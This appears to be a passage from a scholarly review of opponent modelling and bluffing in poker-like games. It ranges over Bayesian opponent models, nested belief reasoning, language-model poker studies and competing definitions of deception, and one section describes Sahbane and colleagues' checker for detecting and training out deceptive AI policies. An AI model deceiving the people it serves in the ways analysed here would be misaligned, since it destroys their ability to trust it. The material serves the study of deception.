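For every extra tenth of her jacks that she bets, she wins 0.04 more chips from this caller, but the result she can guarantee against any opponent falls by 0.05 chips. *StratFormer* (2026) makes the general point that the best response to an opponent model can be highly exploitable if the model is wrong.

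*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) mentions two standard ways to limit losses when the opponent model is wrong. An *ε-safe best response* wins as much as possible against the model while keeping exploitability below a chosen limit, ε. In the one-bet game, a bettor willing to risk a twelfth of a chip bets half her jacks. A *restricted Nash response* assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the player most. Under this method, the bettor switches abruptly from bluffing at the equilibrium rate to bluffing with every jack as p rises past 5/9.

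The only fact these calculations use about the caller is that he calls 40% of bets. Her best reply is the same whether he folds because he thinks she never bluffs, because he is short of money or because he is bored, so here she needs only an opponent model that predicts actions. *Theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others and predict their actions from these, would add an explanation of why he folds, which she doesn't need.

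Some recent programs described as using beliefs also need only to predict their opponents' actions. *SAGE* (2026) describes a language-model player for Leduc hold'em that starts from equilibrium play and departs from it according to the opponent's probable type. In one example, equilibrium play would bet a queen 85% of the time, but the program checks because it assigns a 97% probability to the opponent being a "Nit", a player who continues only with strong hands. This is a strategy belief, a belief about how the opponent plays, and the program can use it without modeling what a Nit thinks.

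### Learning how a fixed opponent plays

The bettor still has to discover the 40%. The standard approach starts with a *prior*, a distribution over the strategies that the opponent might be using, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each hand. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, applied this to hold'em. If β is a possible opponent strategy, then after a set of observed hands H₁, H₂, …,

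P(β | hands) ∝ P(β) × P(H₁ | β) × P(H₂ | β) × …

The caller's calling rate is easy to estimate because his calls and folds are public. Suppose the bettor starts with a mild prior, equivalent to having seen two calls and two folds. After three calls and seven folds, her estimate of his calling rate is (3 + 2)/(10 + 4), or 36%, and she should put the chance that it is above two in three at less than 1%. Ten bets are enough to justify bluffing, provided that his calling rate stays the same.

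The caller has a harder time modelling the bettor, because he never sees her card when he folds. Southey and colleagues handle such hands by adding up the probability of the observed play over every card the opponent might have held. If she bets her kings at rate k and her jacks at rate b, the probability that she bets is ½k + ½b. He can't tell from a bet he folds to whether she was bluffing, but it is evidence against strategies that rarely bet.

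Southey and colleagues compared their method with Vexbot, an earlier program that estimated an opponent's play from observed frequencies. Vexbot could get stuck estimating that its opponent always had a winning hand. It would then fold, and so would not see the opponent's cards, which could have corrected the mistake.

Given a probability distribution over its opponent's possible strategies, a program can choose the reply that maximises its average winnings over the whole distribution, which is called *Bayesian best response*. It can also reply only to the most probable strategy, or draw one strategy at random according to the probabilities and reply to that, which is called *Thompson's response*. Exact calculation was too slow, so Southey and colleagues drew 1,000 strategies from the prior before each match and updated probabilities only for those. In 200-hand matches of Leduc hold'em against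 opponents drawn from the same prior, all three methods won more than Vexbot and more than equilibrium play. The three performed similarly because one sampled strategy usually became much more probable than the rest within twenty hands. In Texas hold'em, Thompson's response was only slightly ahead of Vexbot, and only late in the match.

Southey and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian method does best when the opponent is drawn from the program's own prior. They also call it unrealistic to assume, as they do, that the opponent's strategy never changes and does not depend on the program's.

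Their prior for Texas hold'em includes second-order beliefs, which the equilibrium programs lack. An expert described each possible opponent with ten numbers. Five cover how the opponent plays, such as how strong a hand it needs to raise and how often it bluffs compared with equilibrium. The other five, the second-order beliefs, describe how the opponent thinks the program plays. They meet the explicit-variable standard because they help generate the strategies that the program replies to. However, they stay the same throughout a match, whatever the program does. No experiment removed them, so we don't know whether they helped.

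Ganzfried showed that a method of this kind can fail even against an opponent who never changes. He calls a method *consistent* if its model approaches the opponent's true strategy as the number of games grows. His counterexample uses Rock-Paper-Scissors. The opponent plays each action a third of the time, and the program has sampled three candidate strategies:

| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product |
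|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

An equal mixture of the three candidates matches the opponent's play exactly. But over t games the opponent plays each action about t/3 times, so the probability of the record under each candidate is roughly the product of its three action probabilities raised to the power t/3. After 300 games, C is only (0.030/0.032)¹⁰⁰, or 0.0016, times as probable as A, and B's probability is close to zero. The program's probability for A approaches 1, although A is wrong. It then plays Scissors in every game, with a predicted gain of 0.2 points per game and an actual average of zero.

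The fault lies in the sampling, since Ganzfried accepts that an exact calculation over all strategies would be consistent. That calculation is impractical, so he proposes searching the whole space of strategies for the most probable one. He describes a strategy by the probabilities of complete sequences of the opponent's actions, so the search can't get stuck at a strategy that is only locally the most probable. His proof that this finds the true strategy requires the prior to allow that strategy, different strategies to produce different observations, and play to keep reaching every situation the program is meant to learn about. Exploiting the opponent can break the last condition. For example, a first player in Kuhn poker who has learned to bet every hand never sees what her opponent does after a check.

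Ganzfried tested the methods as first player in Kuhn poker against 100 randomly generated opponents, for 3,000 hands each. The sampling methods used ten candidates. Average winnings at the end, in chips per hand, were:

| Method | Winnings |
|---|---|
| Best response, knowing the opponent's strategy | 0.576 |
| Ganzfried's method | 0.573 |
| Bayesian best response, sampled | 0.557 |
| Thompson's response, sampled | 0.547 |
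| Most probable sampled strategy | 0.537 |
| Best equilibrium strategy for each opponent | 0.173 |

Opponent modelling thus earned about 0.4 chips more than equilibrium play, while consistency added less than 0.02 to the best of the older methods. Most of the 0.4 came from the prior. These opponents were random on average, so a first player who assumes that every action is equally likely and makes the best reply wins an average of 0.5 chips per hand from them without learning anything. Learning about the individual opponent added about 0.07. Both gains would probably be smaller against people, whose average play is much closer to equilibrium than random play is.

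### Programs that combine equilibrium and exploitation

*Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (Yi and Yi, 2025) proposes a no-limit hold'em agent that learns a near-equilibrium strategy and then adapts to its opponents. The experiments test only the first step, so they don't measure how much the full agent would win. Yi and Yi compared several learning algorithms with a reference strategy on artificial betting situations that contained no opponent to exploit. With two players, a version of CFR that samples hands always chose the action the reference strategy plays most often. Ordinary CFR did so 60% of the time, the same rate as a random player. With three to six players, the sampling version also did no better than random on this measure, agreeing 27% of the time at three players and 2% at six. Yi and Yi disclose that AI performed over 95% of the experimental work, analysis and writing.

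In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent to exploit its opponents. Its network takes as input the hands it has already played against an opponent, and it trained partly against a varied pool of weak players. They report that the agent exploits weak opponents, including kinds absent from its training, without doing worse against equilibrium opponents.

That last result is a weaker safety guarantee than it may seem. In the one-bet game, an equilibrium caller doesn't punish a bettor who bluffs too much, so her results against him can't show how much she would lose to a caller who did. An exploiting agent needs to be tested against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

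### Two callers with the same record

How often an opponent has called is a poor guide to what he will do next when his play depends on what he has seen. Suppose the bettor meets two callers, each of whom has called two of her last five bets. They made those calls out of curiosity and will now follow their beliefs. Both began with the equilibrium expectation that one bet in four is a bluff, held about as firmly as if they had seen three kings and one jack. One caller then saw two kings and now puts the probability of a jack at 1/6, while the other saw two jacks and puts it at 3/6.

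A bettor whose model includes only the 40% calling rate bluffs against both callers. She wins one chip when the caller who saw kings folds and loses two when the caller who saw jacks calls, for an average of −½. If she works out what each caller believes, she bluffs only against the one who saw kings. She still wins that chip, but loses only one by checking her jack against the other caller, so she averages zero.

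She could get the same result without attributing beliefs if her model included a rule such as "he calls more after seeing a bluff". With enough hands, she could learn this rule from his behaviour alone. But attributing a belief to him also lets her predict his play in situations where she has no record. For example, he might give the jack a probability of 0.3. Calling a one-chip bet is profitable if the probability of a jack exceeds ¼, but if the bet doubles to two chips, calling is profitable only if the probability exceeds ⅓. She can predict that he will call the small bet and fold to the large one, even if he has never faced a large one. She couldn't predict this from a record of how often he calls one-chip bets.

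### Models inside models

In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi proposed a general framework for this kind of reasoning, the *interactive POMDP*. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that cannot see the whole state of its world and keeps a probability distribution over the possible states. In the interactive version, the distribution also covers possible models of the other agents. Each model can include the other agent's beliefs, its preferences and what it can observe, and those beliefs can be about the first agent.

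A bettor using such a framework might consider two types of caller equally likely. The trusting type believes that one bet in ten is a bluff, as if he had seen nine bets with a king and one with a jack. He folds nine times in ten. The suspicious type believes that half of bets are bluffs, as if he had seen one of each, and he calls nine times in ten. The bettor therefore expects a call half the time, so she bluffs with a jack, and the caller calls and sees it.

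A suspicious caller was nine times as likely to call, so she raises the probability that she faces one to 90%. She also revises the belief inside each model, because either kind of caller would have learned from the hand. A method that assumes a fixed opponent never makes this second update. The trusting caller would now put the share of bluffs at 2/11 and the suspicious one at 2/3. The trusting caller would still usually fold and the suspicious one would usually call, so she expects a call with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and stops bluffing. One more revealed jack would bring the trusting caller's estimate to 3/12, at which point he would have no reason to keep folding.

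The computation required grows quickly with the depth of nesting. If each model contains ten candidate models of the other player, three levels of nesting produce a thousand combinations. The nesting also has to stop somewhere, usually with an agent that doesn't model anyone. ReBeL's public belief states avoid this computation by assuming that everyone knows everyone's strategy, so they can't represent a caller as trusting or suspicious.

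Some methods that compute second-order beliefs make a similar assumption. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula used by an earlier method called BBM, in which an agent with a hidden role estimates what an observer believes about that role. Leaving out the notation for what each party can see, the estimate after an action a is

b̂′(z) = π(a | z) b̂(z) / Σ π(a | z′) b̂(z′),

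where b̂(z) is the observer's supposed probability for role z and π is the agent's own policy. If the hidden role is a jack or a king and the agent bets one jack in three, the formula returns the familiar ¼ after a bet. It has an explicit variable for another agent's belief, but it fills that variable by supposing that the observer knows how the agent behaves. The trusting caller would need a different π in the formula, one that represents what he thinks her policy is.

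### How many orders help?

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How Much Does it Help to Know What She Knows you Know?*, simulated agents that reason about each other to different depths. A zero-order agent predicts its opponent from past behaviour alone. A first-order agent can also consider what it would do in its opponent's position. For example, a first-order agent that has often chosen Rock expects a zero-order opponent to choose Paper, so it chooses Scissors. A second-order agent considers that its opponent may be making that first-order calculation about it, and so on for higher orders.

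Each order of theory of mind gives these agents one more prediction of the opponent's next move. Unlike the level-k players that go round in cycles, these agents track how accurate each prediction has been against the current opponent and can ignore the ones that fail. A second-order agent can therefore behave like a first-order or zero-order one when that works better.

The agents played three versions of repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors and a longer game called Limited Bidding, in which each move affects the choices available later. In all four games, first-order agents clearly beat zero-order agents, and second-order agents clearly beat first-order ones. De Weerd and colleagues ran 6.5 million simulated games of Limited Bidding for each of these pairings, varying how quickly the agents adjusted their beliefs. In that game, third-order agents scored close to zero against second-order agents,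 so the extra order gave them almost no advantage. A fourth order helped only under specific circumstances.

One likely reason for the drop is that a second-order agent already has three predictions to choose from. When one stops working, it can switch to another, and an opponent has to predict the switch as well as the reasoning. The simulations also pair agents that follow definite rules, which gives the deeper agent a pattern to detect. A player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability has no pattern that an agent of any order can exploit. Much the same reason explains why Ataraxos did not need to adapt to its opponents.

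De Weerd and colleagues gave their agents the rules for attributing beliefs. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead trained a network, ToMnet, to model other agents from examples of them moving around a small grid to collect objects. One component summarises an agent's past episodes as a "character", another summarises its behaviour in the current episode as a "mental state", and a third uses both to predict what the agent will do next. For agents that chose actions with fixed random probabilities, ToMnet learned to predict nearly as well as exact Bayesian inference.

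Rabinowitz and colleagues then used agents that could see only part of the grid and so could be wrong about the rest. This resembles the Sally-Anne test for children, in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. The researchers report that ToMnet learned to predict behaviour based on false beliefs and, with further training, to output the beliefs themselves. They had a record of each agent's beliefs because the agents had learned to estimate where the objects were.

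ToMnet was an important early demonstration that a network can learn to represent another agent's belief as false, but its task was much easier than a card player's. Its input included the whole grid, while a poker player has to guess both the hidden cards and what the opponent believes about them. The agents it observed also had no information about it, so they had no beliefs about it and no reason to mislead it.

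### Language models at the poker table

Language models can describe their opponents in writing, which makes them appealing to test. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three copies of Anthropic's Claude played Texas hold'em for 100 hands per session. Lin and Hou varied whether the agents could keep notes between hands and whether they received advice on poker strategy, and ran five sessions of each combination. The agents that kept notes wrote increasingly elaborate descriptions of their opponents. Those without notes scored zero on the study's theory-of-mind scale in all ten sessions.

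The notes include both kinds of opponent model. "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn" predicts an action, while "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through" attributes a belief to the opponent and predicts an action from it. Note-keepers also followed a standard "tight-aggressive" pattern less often, in 67–68% of their opening decisions compared with 78–79% for the others.

But the perfect split between the groups may be due more to the scoring than to the agents. Claude, which played every hand, also assigned the scores by reading the notes, and the agents without memory had instructions not to write any. (A second language model, GPT-4o, scored a sample of the notes and mostly agreed.) The notes also weren't very accurate. Of 56 labels describing how an opponent behaved, 55% pointed in the right direction, which is indistinguishable from guessing. There may have been few differences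 to find, since every player was the same model. The agents did tend to write stronger descriptions of opponents who differed more from the rest of the table (a correlation of 0.36). Lin and Hou did not check whether any of the beliefs that the notes attributed to opponents were true, so we can't say whether "he" knew that the writer was tight.

*Game Arena* (2026) gives language models better conditions for learning about each other. Its two-player no-limit hold'em matches reveal both players' cards after every hand, even after a fold, so no model gets stuck the way Vexbot did. The organisers also deal the same cards twice with the seats swapped, which removes much of the luck. This design can measure whether a model wins more as it learns an opponent's habits, but not whether it does so by working out what the opponent believes or by counting how often the opponent folds.

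The best-controlled poker experiment of 2026 is the three-player Kuhn poker study by Sobotka and colleagues, although it tested only for state beliefs. The researchers used probes to decode the models' beliefs, then wrote those beliefs into the models' prompts. The models' actions followed the written beliefs more closely than the unwritten ones, but the models did not consistently win more.

The best design for testing beliefs about beliefs uses a simpler game. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker scores a point for choosing the same place as the hider and loses one otherwise. The opponents were algorithms, some of which used zero-, first- or second-order theory of mind, with known rules for updating their beliefs. The researchers could therefore compare what an opponent expected the model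 to do in each round with what the model reported.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, was typically off by about 16 percentage points when it estimated this expectation from the record of play. Answering "50%" every time would have been off by about 11 points. Asking the model to report the opponent's belief before predicting its move did not reliably improve the prediction. Nested reasoning itself was not the difficulty, because GPT-5.4 reproduced the opponent's action probabilities almost perfectly in 52 of 54 decisions when Xie and colleagues supplied the opponent's exact updating rules.

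They then gave the model the opponent's true belief in place of its own estimate, without the rules. On another set of 54 decisions, its choices matched the best available action 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. Shuffled beliefs led to worse choices than the model's own estimates did, so the content of the beliefs mattered. But choosing an action is easy once the belief is known, because a hider who expects the seeker on the left will usually go right, and a seeker who knows that expectation needs only one more inference. The gain shows how much an accurate second-order belief helps in this game, but the model couldn't form one by itself.

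Another of their experiments shows how far play can improve without such beliefs. Xie and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good choices, and its average score as seeker against the second-order opponent rose from −13.5 to +2.3 per 50-round match. In a separate check, a version also trained to write out its strategy still reported opponents' beliefs less accurately than a constant guess of 50% would. With only two hiding places, a player needs to know which one the opponent is more likely to choose, and habits in the opponent's past moves often reveal this.

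## Does deception require a model of the victim's beliefs?

A hider who goes right because the seeker expects her on the left benefits from his mistake, whether she worked out what he was thinking or only noticed a habit in his moves. Whether she deceived him in both cases is less clear, and experts on games disagree about the same point in bluffing. Moravčík and colleagues quote John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, who described bluffing as "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do". A player who asks this is forming a second-order belief. Tuomas Sandholm sees bluffing as a mathematical phenomenon that emerges from the algorithm, a view in which this question plays no part. Von Neumann's own maximin reasoning doesn't require it either, since a bettor can find her bluffing rate by comparing worst cases.

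Sandholm and Brown (2017), answering readers' questions in *Science AMA Series*, said that Libratus never looked at its opponents' cards, even after a hand had revealed them. In each hand it used only its own cards, the cards on the table and the betting so far. They worried more about what the professionals might learn from Libratus. A program that never bluffed would have a "tell", a habit that gives away its cards, and good players would find it. On this account, bluffing serves to conceal the program's cards, and the program need not be designed to make its opponent believe anything in particular.

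Yet the Communications of the ACM article that quotes Sandholm on mathematics also says that winning more money at poker requires "deception about the strength of one's hidden cards". The two statements are compatible if a player can deceive without considering the victim's beliefs. Whether that is possible depends on the definition of deception, which philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists define differently.

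### Four definitions

James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Mahon points out that "deceive" is a success verb, so an attempt that convinces nobody is not deception. The deceiver need not say anything. Someone can deceive a thief by packing a bag as though leaving for a holiday, and a player can deceive an opponent by placing a bet.

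Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, gives a similar short definition, "intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs". In his fuller account, the deceiver need not think the belief is false, as long as he doesn't think it is true. A man who persuades a friend that a bridge is safe, when he has no idea whether it is, deceives her if the bridge is dangerous.

The word "intentionally" makes this definition demanding. Mahon's review *Lying and Deception*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, repeats an example from Carson's book, in which a witness gives false testimony because he fears the defendant will kill him. The witness has to say the words but doesn't need anyone to believe them, so if the jury believes him, that is an unintended side effect. The same distinction applies to poker. Suppose a bettor bets a jack because she knows the caller can't afford to lose another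 chip. If he folds because he thinks she holds the king, she didn't intend his mistake. To intend it, she would have to represent him as believing that she holds the king, which is a second-order belief.

Biologists can't use this definition for much of what they call deception. Some female fireflies answer the males of another species with that species' mating flash, then eat the males that arrive. Nobody supposes that the female intends the male to believe anything. William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, who study animal communication, and the philosopher Brian Skyrms therefore require instead that the sender benefit from a misleading signal. For Skyrms, a signal is misleading if it makes the true state of the world less probable for the receiver, or a false one more probable. It is deceptive if it does this systematically and in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

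Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, think that most biologists and philosophers have defined deception badly, and propose that deceptive states are those with the function of causing misinformative states. A trait's function is usually understood as the effect that explains why the trait exists, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. Some philosophers now apply functional accounts to people too, so that even a human deceiver need not intend to mislead. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) describes how arguments by Artiga and Paternotte and by Don Fallis led its author to stop thinking of deception as a kind of manipulation. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects that functional theories, especially Skyrms's, count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. This is a problem for the general theory, but a small one in poker, where the players' interests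 are opposed.

Economists have a definition of their own. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates deception from lying. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and one can tell a lie without any idea of how the audience will take it. Deception, he says, does require a "theory of mind", because the sender must have a model of how the receiver interprets what she does. A message is deceptive if some other message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. More exactly, message m is deceptive in a given state if there is another message n, after which the receiver thinks the true state possible, such that

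belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × (a belief that rules out the true state),

where p is less than 1. Suppose that the bettor in the one-bet game holds the jack and the caller knows her equilibrium strategy. He gives the jack a probability of ¼ after a bet and 1 after a check. Since ¼ = ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0, the condition holds with p = ¼, and betting the jack is deceptive. Sobel keeps the word "bluff" for deceptive actions that the sender would not have chosen if the receiver had known the truth. A bet with the jack passes that test as well, because a caller who could see the card would always call.

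A receiver who ignores a message can't be deceived by it in this sense. In Crawford's invasion game, for example, the attacker's false announcement doesn't deceive the defender at equilibrium, because the defender's beliefs are the same whatever the attacker says.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Francis Ward developed with other colleagues for AI agents. It refers only to what the agents do and would do:

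- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false.
- An agent intends an outcome, roughly, if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so that it would be willing to switch if the outcome were going to happen anyway.
- One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief, and the deceiver doesn't share that belief.

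Their main example is a small war game. A signaller is strong nine times in ten and otherwise weak. It defends or retreats, then a target sees this move and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns two points for avoiding an attack and one for defending when strong or retreating when weak. At equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only after a retreat.

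A weak signaller thus earns two points by defending and would earn one by retreating. The target does not attack, although it would have if it had observed that the signaller was weak, so by the definition it believes that the signaller is strong. If the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and earn an extra point, so it defends in order to prevent the attack, and all the conditions for deception hold.

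Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks these conditions in every possible starting situation. The checker needs the rules of the game, both players' policies and a harmless policy for comparison. It doesn't examine an agent's internal activity, so it can identify deception, in this sense, even in an agent that has no model of its victim. When they used it during training to reject deceptive policies, agents in two toy games learned the best honest ones. An alternative method, which trained the signaller as though its actions could not affect the target, also prevented deception. But in the second game, where the signaller can earn points only by influencing the target, the agent trained this way learned nothing. The checker's exhaustive search would be hard to run on a game the size of poker.

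### Four bettors and one bluff

The definitions are easiest to compare on a hand where the victim is clearly wrong. Suppose a bettor bets with a jack, and the caller folds because he is sure she never bluffs. He has a false belief under every definition, so the definitions disagree only about the bettor.

The bettor could be a stored table of equilibrium probabilities, like Cepheus; a program that searches over public belief states, like ReBeL; a model-free network, like DeepNash; or an agent that keeps an explicit estimate of what this particular caller believes.

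| Bettor | Intends a false belief? | Has the function of misleading? | Deceives on Sobel's definition? | Deceives on the causal definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | No | Yes, from training | Only with beliefs supplied by an analyst | No, once the table is fixed |
| Public-belief searcher | Probably not | Yes, from solving the game | Yes | Unclear |
| Model-free network | No evidence that it does | Yes, from training | Only with beliefs supplied by an analyst, unless it has learned a model | No, once training stops |
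| Agent with a model of the caller's beliefs | Yes, if it bets because he will believe "king" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The searcher comes closer to intending to deceive than the table does, because it calculates the probability of a jack after a bet and uses the result. But it calculates ¼, while this caller puts the probability at zero. More importantly, it searches for a bluffing rate that gives a fully informed caller no advantage. Its plan works equally well if the caller knows its strategy, so it would be strange to call the plan an intention to make him believe something false. The agent with a model of the caller does have such an intention. It bets the jack because it predicts that he will take the bet as a sign of a king, and it would check the jack against a more suspicious caller.

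Only that last agent could intend a double bluff, which is an honest act that the deceiver wants the victim to disbelieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a joke about a traveller who truthfully says he is going to Pinsk so that a distrustful companion will conclude he is going to Minsk. A bettor with a king might bet in the hope of looking like a bluffer. An equilibrium table also bets every king, but it does so whatever the caller suspects.

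The functional accounts most readily classify bluffing as deception. Training makes betting the jack more likely when callers fold too often, much as natural selection favours the false flash when enough males respond to it. Although training rewards folds regardless of what the caller believes, a bluff still works by putting the caller in the same state as a king's bet would, and callers learn to fold in that state because most bets come from kings. The state need not be a belief in any rich sense, because it only has to register the bet and make folding more likely, which a caller's own stored table can do.

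The requirement that the sender benefit at the receiver's expense is harder to apply. Against an equilibrium caller, a player with the jack earns the same on average whether she bets or checks, so a single bluff brings her no expected gain and him no expected loss. She benefits from bluffing when she holds the king, because he could safely fold to every bet if she never bluffed. Bluffing can still count as deceptive on a functional account, but the function has to belong to the whole policy of sometimes betting jacks.

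Whether the table deceives under Sobel's definition depends on whether one follows his formula or his explanation of it. The formula uses only the receiver's beliefs after each message. An analyst can fill these in for any bettor, including a table, and find that the bet was deceptive. But Sobel's explanation refers to the beliefs that the sender attributes to the receiver, and a table attributes none. The searcher does attribute beliefs to the caller, ¼ after a bet and 1 after a check. The first figure is wrong for this caller, whose actual belief after a bet is zero, but the bet still counts as deceptive because zero is even further from the truth.

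The causal definition excludes the table for another reason. Sahbane and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A finished table keeps betting a jack one time in three whatever happens, and a network whose weights no longer change also keeps the same policy. The process that trained either of them, however, would count as an agent.

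A searcher does recalculate when the rules change, but the test for intention gives an awkward result. The searcher assumes that the caller calls two times in three, and against such a caller bluffing earns no more than checking. The chance of a fold therefore gives the searcher no reason to prefer the bluff, whereas the weak signaller in the war game had a point to gain. The agent that models the caller expects to win a chip by betting and lose one by checking. It would have no need to bet if the caller were going to surrender his chip even after a check, so by the test it intends the fold.

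### Is a caller who knows the odds misled?

The caller who trusted the bettor completely was easy to deceive. An informed caller gives the jack a probability of ¼ after a bet, which is exactly right. The traditional definition of deception requires the victim to acquire a false belief, and it is hard to name one that this caller has acquired.

The same puzzle arises for mimicry in animals. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, observe that an animal that receives a mimic's signal learns something true, that it faces either the real thing or a mimic. Mimicry is a standard example of animal deception, yet it doesn't seem to meet the traditional definition. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, asks whether a predator's false mating signal is still deceptive once the prey have adapted to account for it. It recalls a business executive's defence that a lie may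 not be a lie if everyone knows about it.

Some economists accept this conclusion. Sobel quotes Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani, who take deception to involve false beliefs, which they call "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". If they are right, when an equilibrium program deceives an opponent, it is because the opponent doesn't know the program's strategy.

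Sobel's answer is that a belief can follow correctly from the evidence and still be far from the truth in the hand being played. He calls a belief *rational* if it follows by Bayes' rule from the sender's strategy, and *inaccurate* if it gives the true state a probability below one. The informed caller's ¼ is both. A standard measure of error shows how they fit together. It takes the difference between the probability he gives the jack and the truth (1 if she holds it and 0 if she doesn't) and squares it:

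| Bettor's card | Error before she acts | Error after a bet |
|---|---|---|
| King | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Jack | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Average over all bets | 0.25 | 0.19 |

On average, then, a bet gives the caller useful information. But when she holds the jack, her bet more than doubles his error, whereas he would have known her card if she had checked. He knows she has the jack in a quarter of the hands she bets, but he can't tell which ones.

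Leaving someone far from the truth is not always deception. A weather forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain on a day when it rains does this to her listeners, but nobody would say that she deceived them. Unlike the forecaster, the bettor knows the answer, because she can see the jack, and she takes an action that makes it look less likely. Even a stored table uses this information, since it has separate rows for the jack and the king. The knowledge that separates the bluff from an unlucky forecast is therefore about the bettor's own card and is not a belief about the caller.

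The verdict also depends on what the receiver's belief is compared with. Skyrms compares it with the receiver's belief before the signal, and Sobel with the belief another message would have produced. Both standards count a bluff in the one-bet game as deceptive, because the caller then gives a probability of only ¼ to the bettor being weak, compared with ½ at the start and 1 after a check. They disagree about the war game. Since the signaller always defends, the target still believes with probability 0.9 that the signaller is strong, so the signal has not misinformed it in Skyrms's sense. But a retreat would have led the target to attack, presumably because it would have concluded that the signaller was weak. A weak signaller that defends is therefore deceptive by Sobel's standard.

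Someone who finds "deceived" too strong for the informed caller might say instead that the bettor keeps him ignorant. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count this as a negative kind of deception, in which the victim loses a true belief or fails to acquire one. Mahon replies that ignorance is different from error, as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga. A bettor who bet every jack would only keep the caller ignorant, since a bet would leave his credence at ½, but when the equilibrium bettor bets a jack, she raises his credence in the wrong card.

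Fallis and Lewis defend calling the receiver "deceived" by proposing a new theory of what a signal means, under which mimicry does mislead the receiver. *Deception as Mimicry* defends the functional theory against objections from Fallis and Lewis, among others, and argues that signalling games encourage the wrong kind of answer, partly because they direct attention to the deceptive signal. The dispute is unsettled, but in all these proposals the informed caller's error, if it is one, comes from the bettor's card and strategy, and it is the same error whether the bettor reasons about the caller's beliefs or rolls a die.

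### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Animal researchers have faced a similar problem since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. The food-competition experiment that Labash and colleagues adapted for artificial agents comes from this research. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello found that subordinate chimpanzees preferred food that a dominant rival could not see. In a later version, subordinates went for the food more often when the rival had not watched an experimenter hide it. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees know something about what others have seen.

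Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues answered that the animals could be following a rule about behaviour, such as "a dominant goes for food that it was facing when someone put it down". They argued that a chimpanzee can't observe a belief, so a mind-reading chimpanzee would have to infer it from cues like the rival's position and the direction of its gaze, then use it to predict what the rival will do. Another chimpanzee could make the same prediction directly from those cues. So for any model of beliefs, some set of behaviour rules predicts the same actions in every situation the experimenter has tested.

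The same argument applies to deceptive play. A bettor could work out what a caller believes, or she could follow a rule such as "he calls more after seeing a bluff". She plays the same way in both cases, and no number of further hands of the same kind will show which she is doing. A successful bluff therefore can't prove that the bluffer was thinking about what the victim believed.

The usual reply is that a model of beliefs helps in new situations, as it did with the caller who had never faced a large bet. It also needs fewer parts. Suppose a caller can learn about the bettor by seeing her cards, reading a record of her past bets or hearing about her from a friend, and that his resulting belief affects whether he calls a small bet, whether he calls a large one and what he answers if the dealer asks what her card is. A set of behaviour rules needs a separate entry for each combination of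 evidence and decision, which makes nine. A belief model needs three links from evidence to belief and three from belief to action. With ten kinds of evidence and ten decisions, the rules need a hundred entries and the belief model needs twenty links. After learning the links separately, the belief model also makes predictions for combinations it has never encountered.

Cecilia Heyes and Povinelli suggested experiments in which a chimpanzee would learn from its own experience whether it could see through an unfamiliar object, then have to predict the behaviour of someone whose view the object might block. Fumihiro Kano, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues ran such a test with great apes in 2019. The apes first found out for themselves whether a barrier was opaque or see-through from close up. They then watched a film in which a person stood behind a barrier that looked the same while someone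 moved an object. Apes that had learned that the barrier was opaque tended to look where the person would wrongly expect the object to be.

The apes had never watched anyone act from behind such a barrier, so they had no chance to learn a behaviour rule for that situation. A critic can still propose a broader rule, such as that individuals search for an object where it was when they last had a clear view. But to apply this rule, an ape would have to use its own experience of seeing to predict what someone else will do, which makes applying the rule harder to distinguish from attributing sight. Applying it might still fall short of attributing belief.

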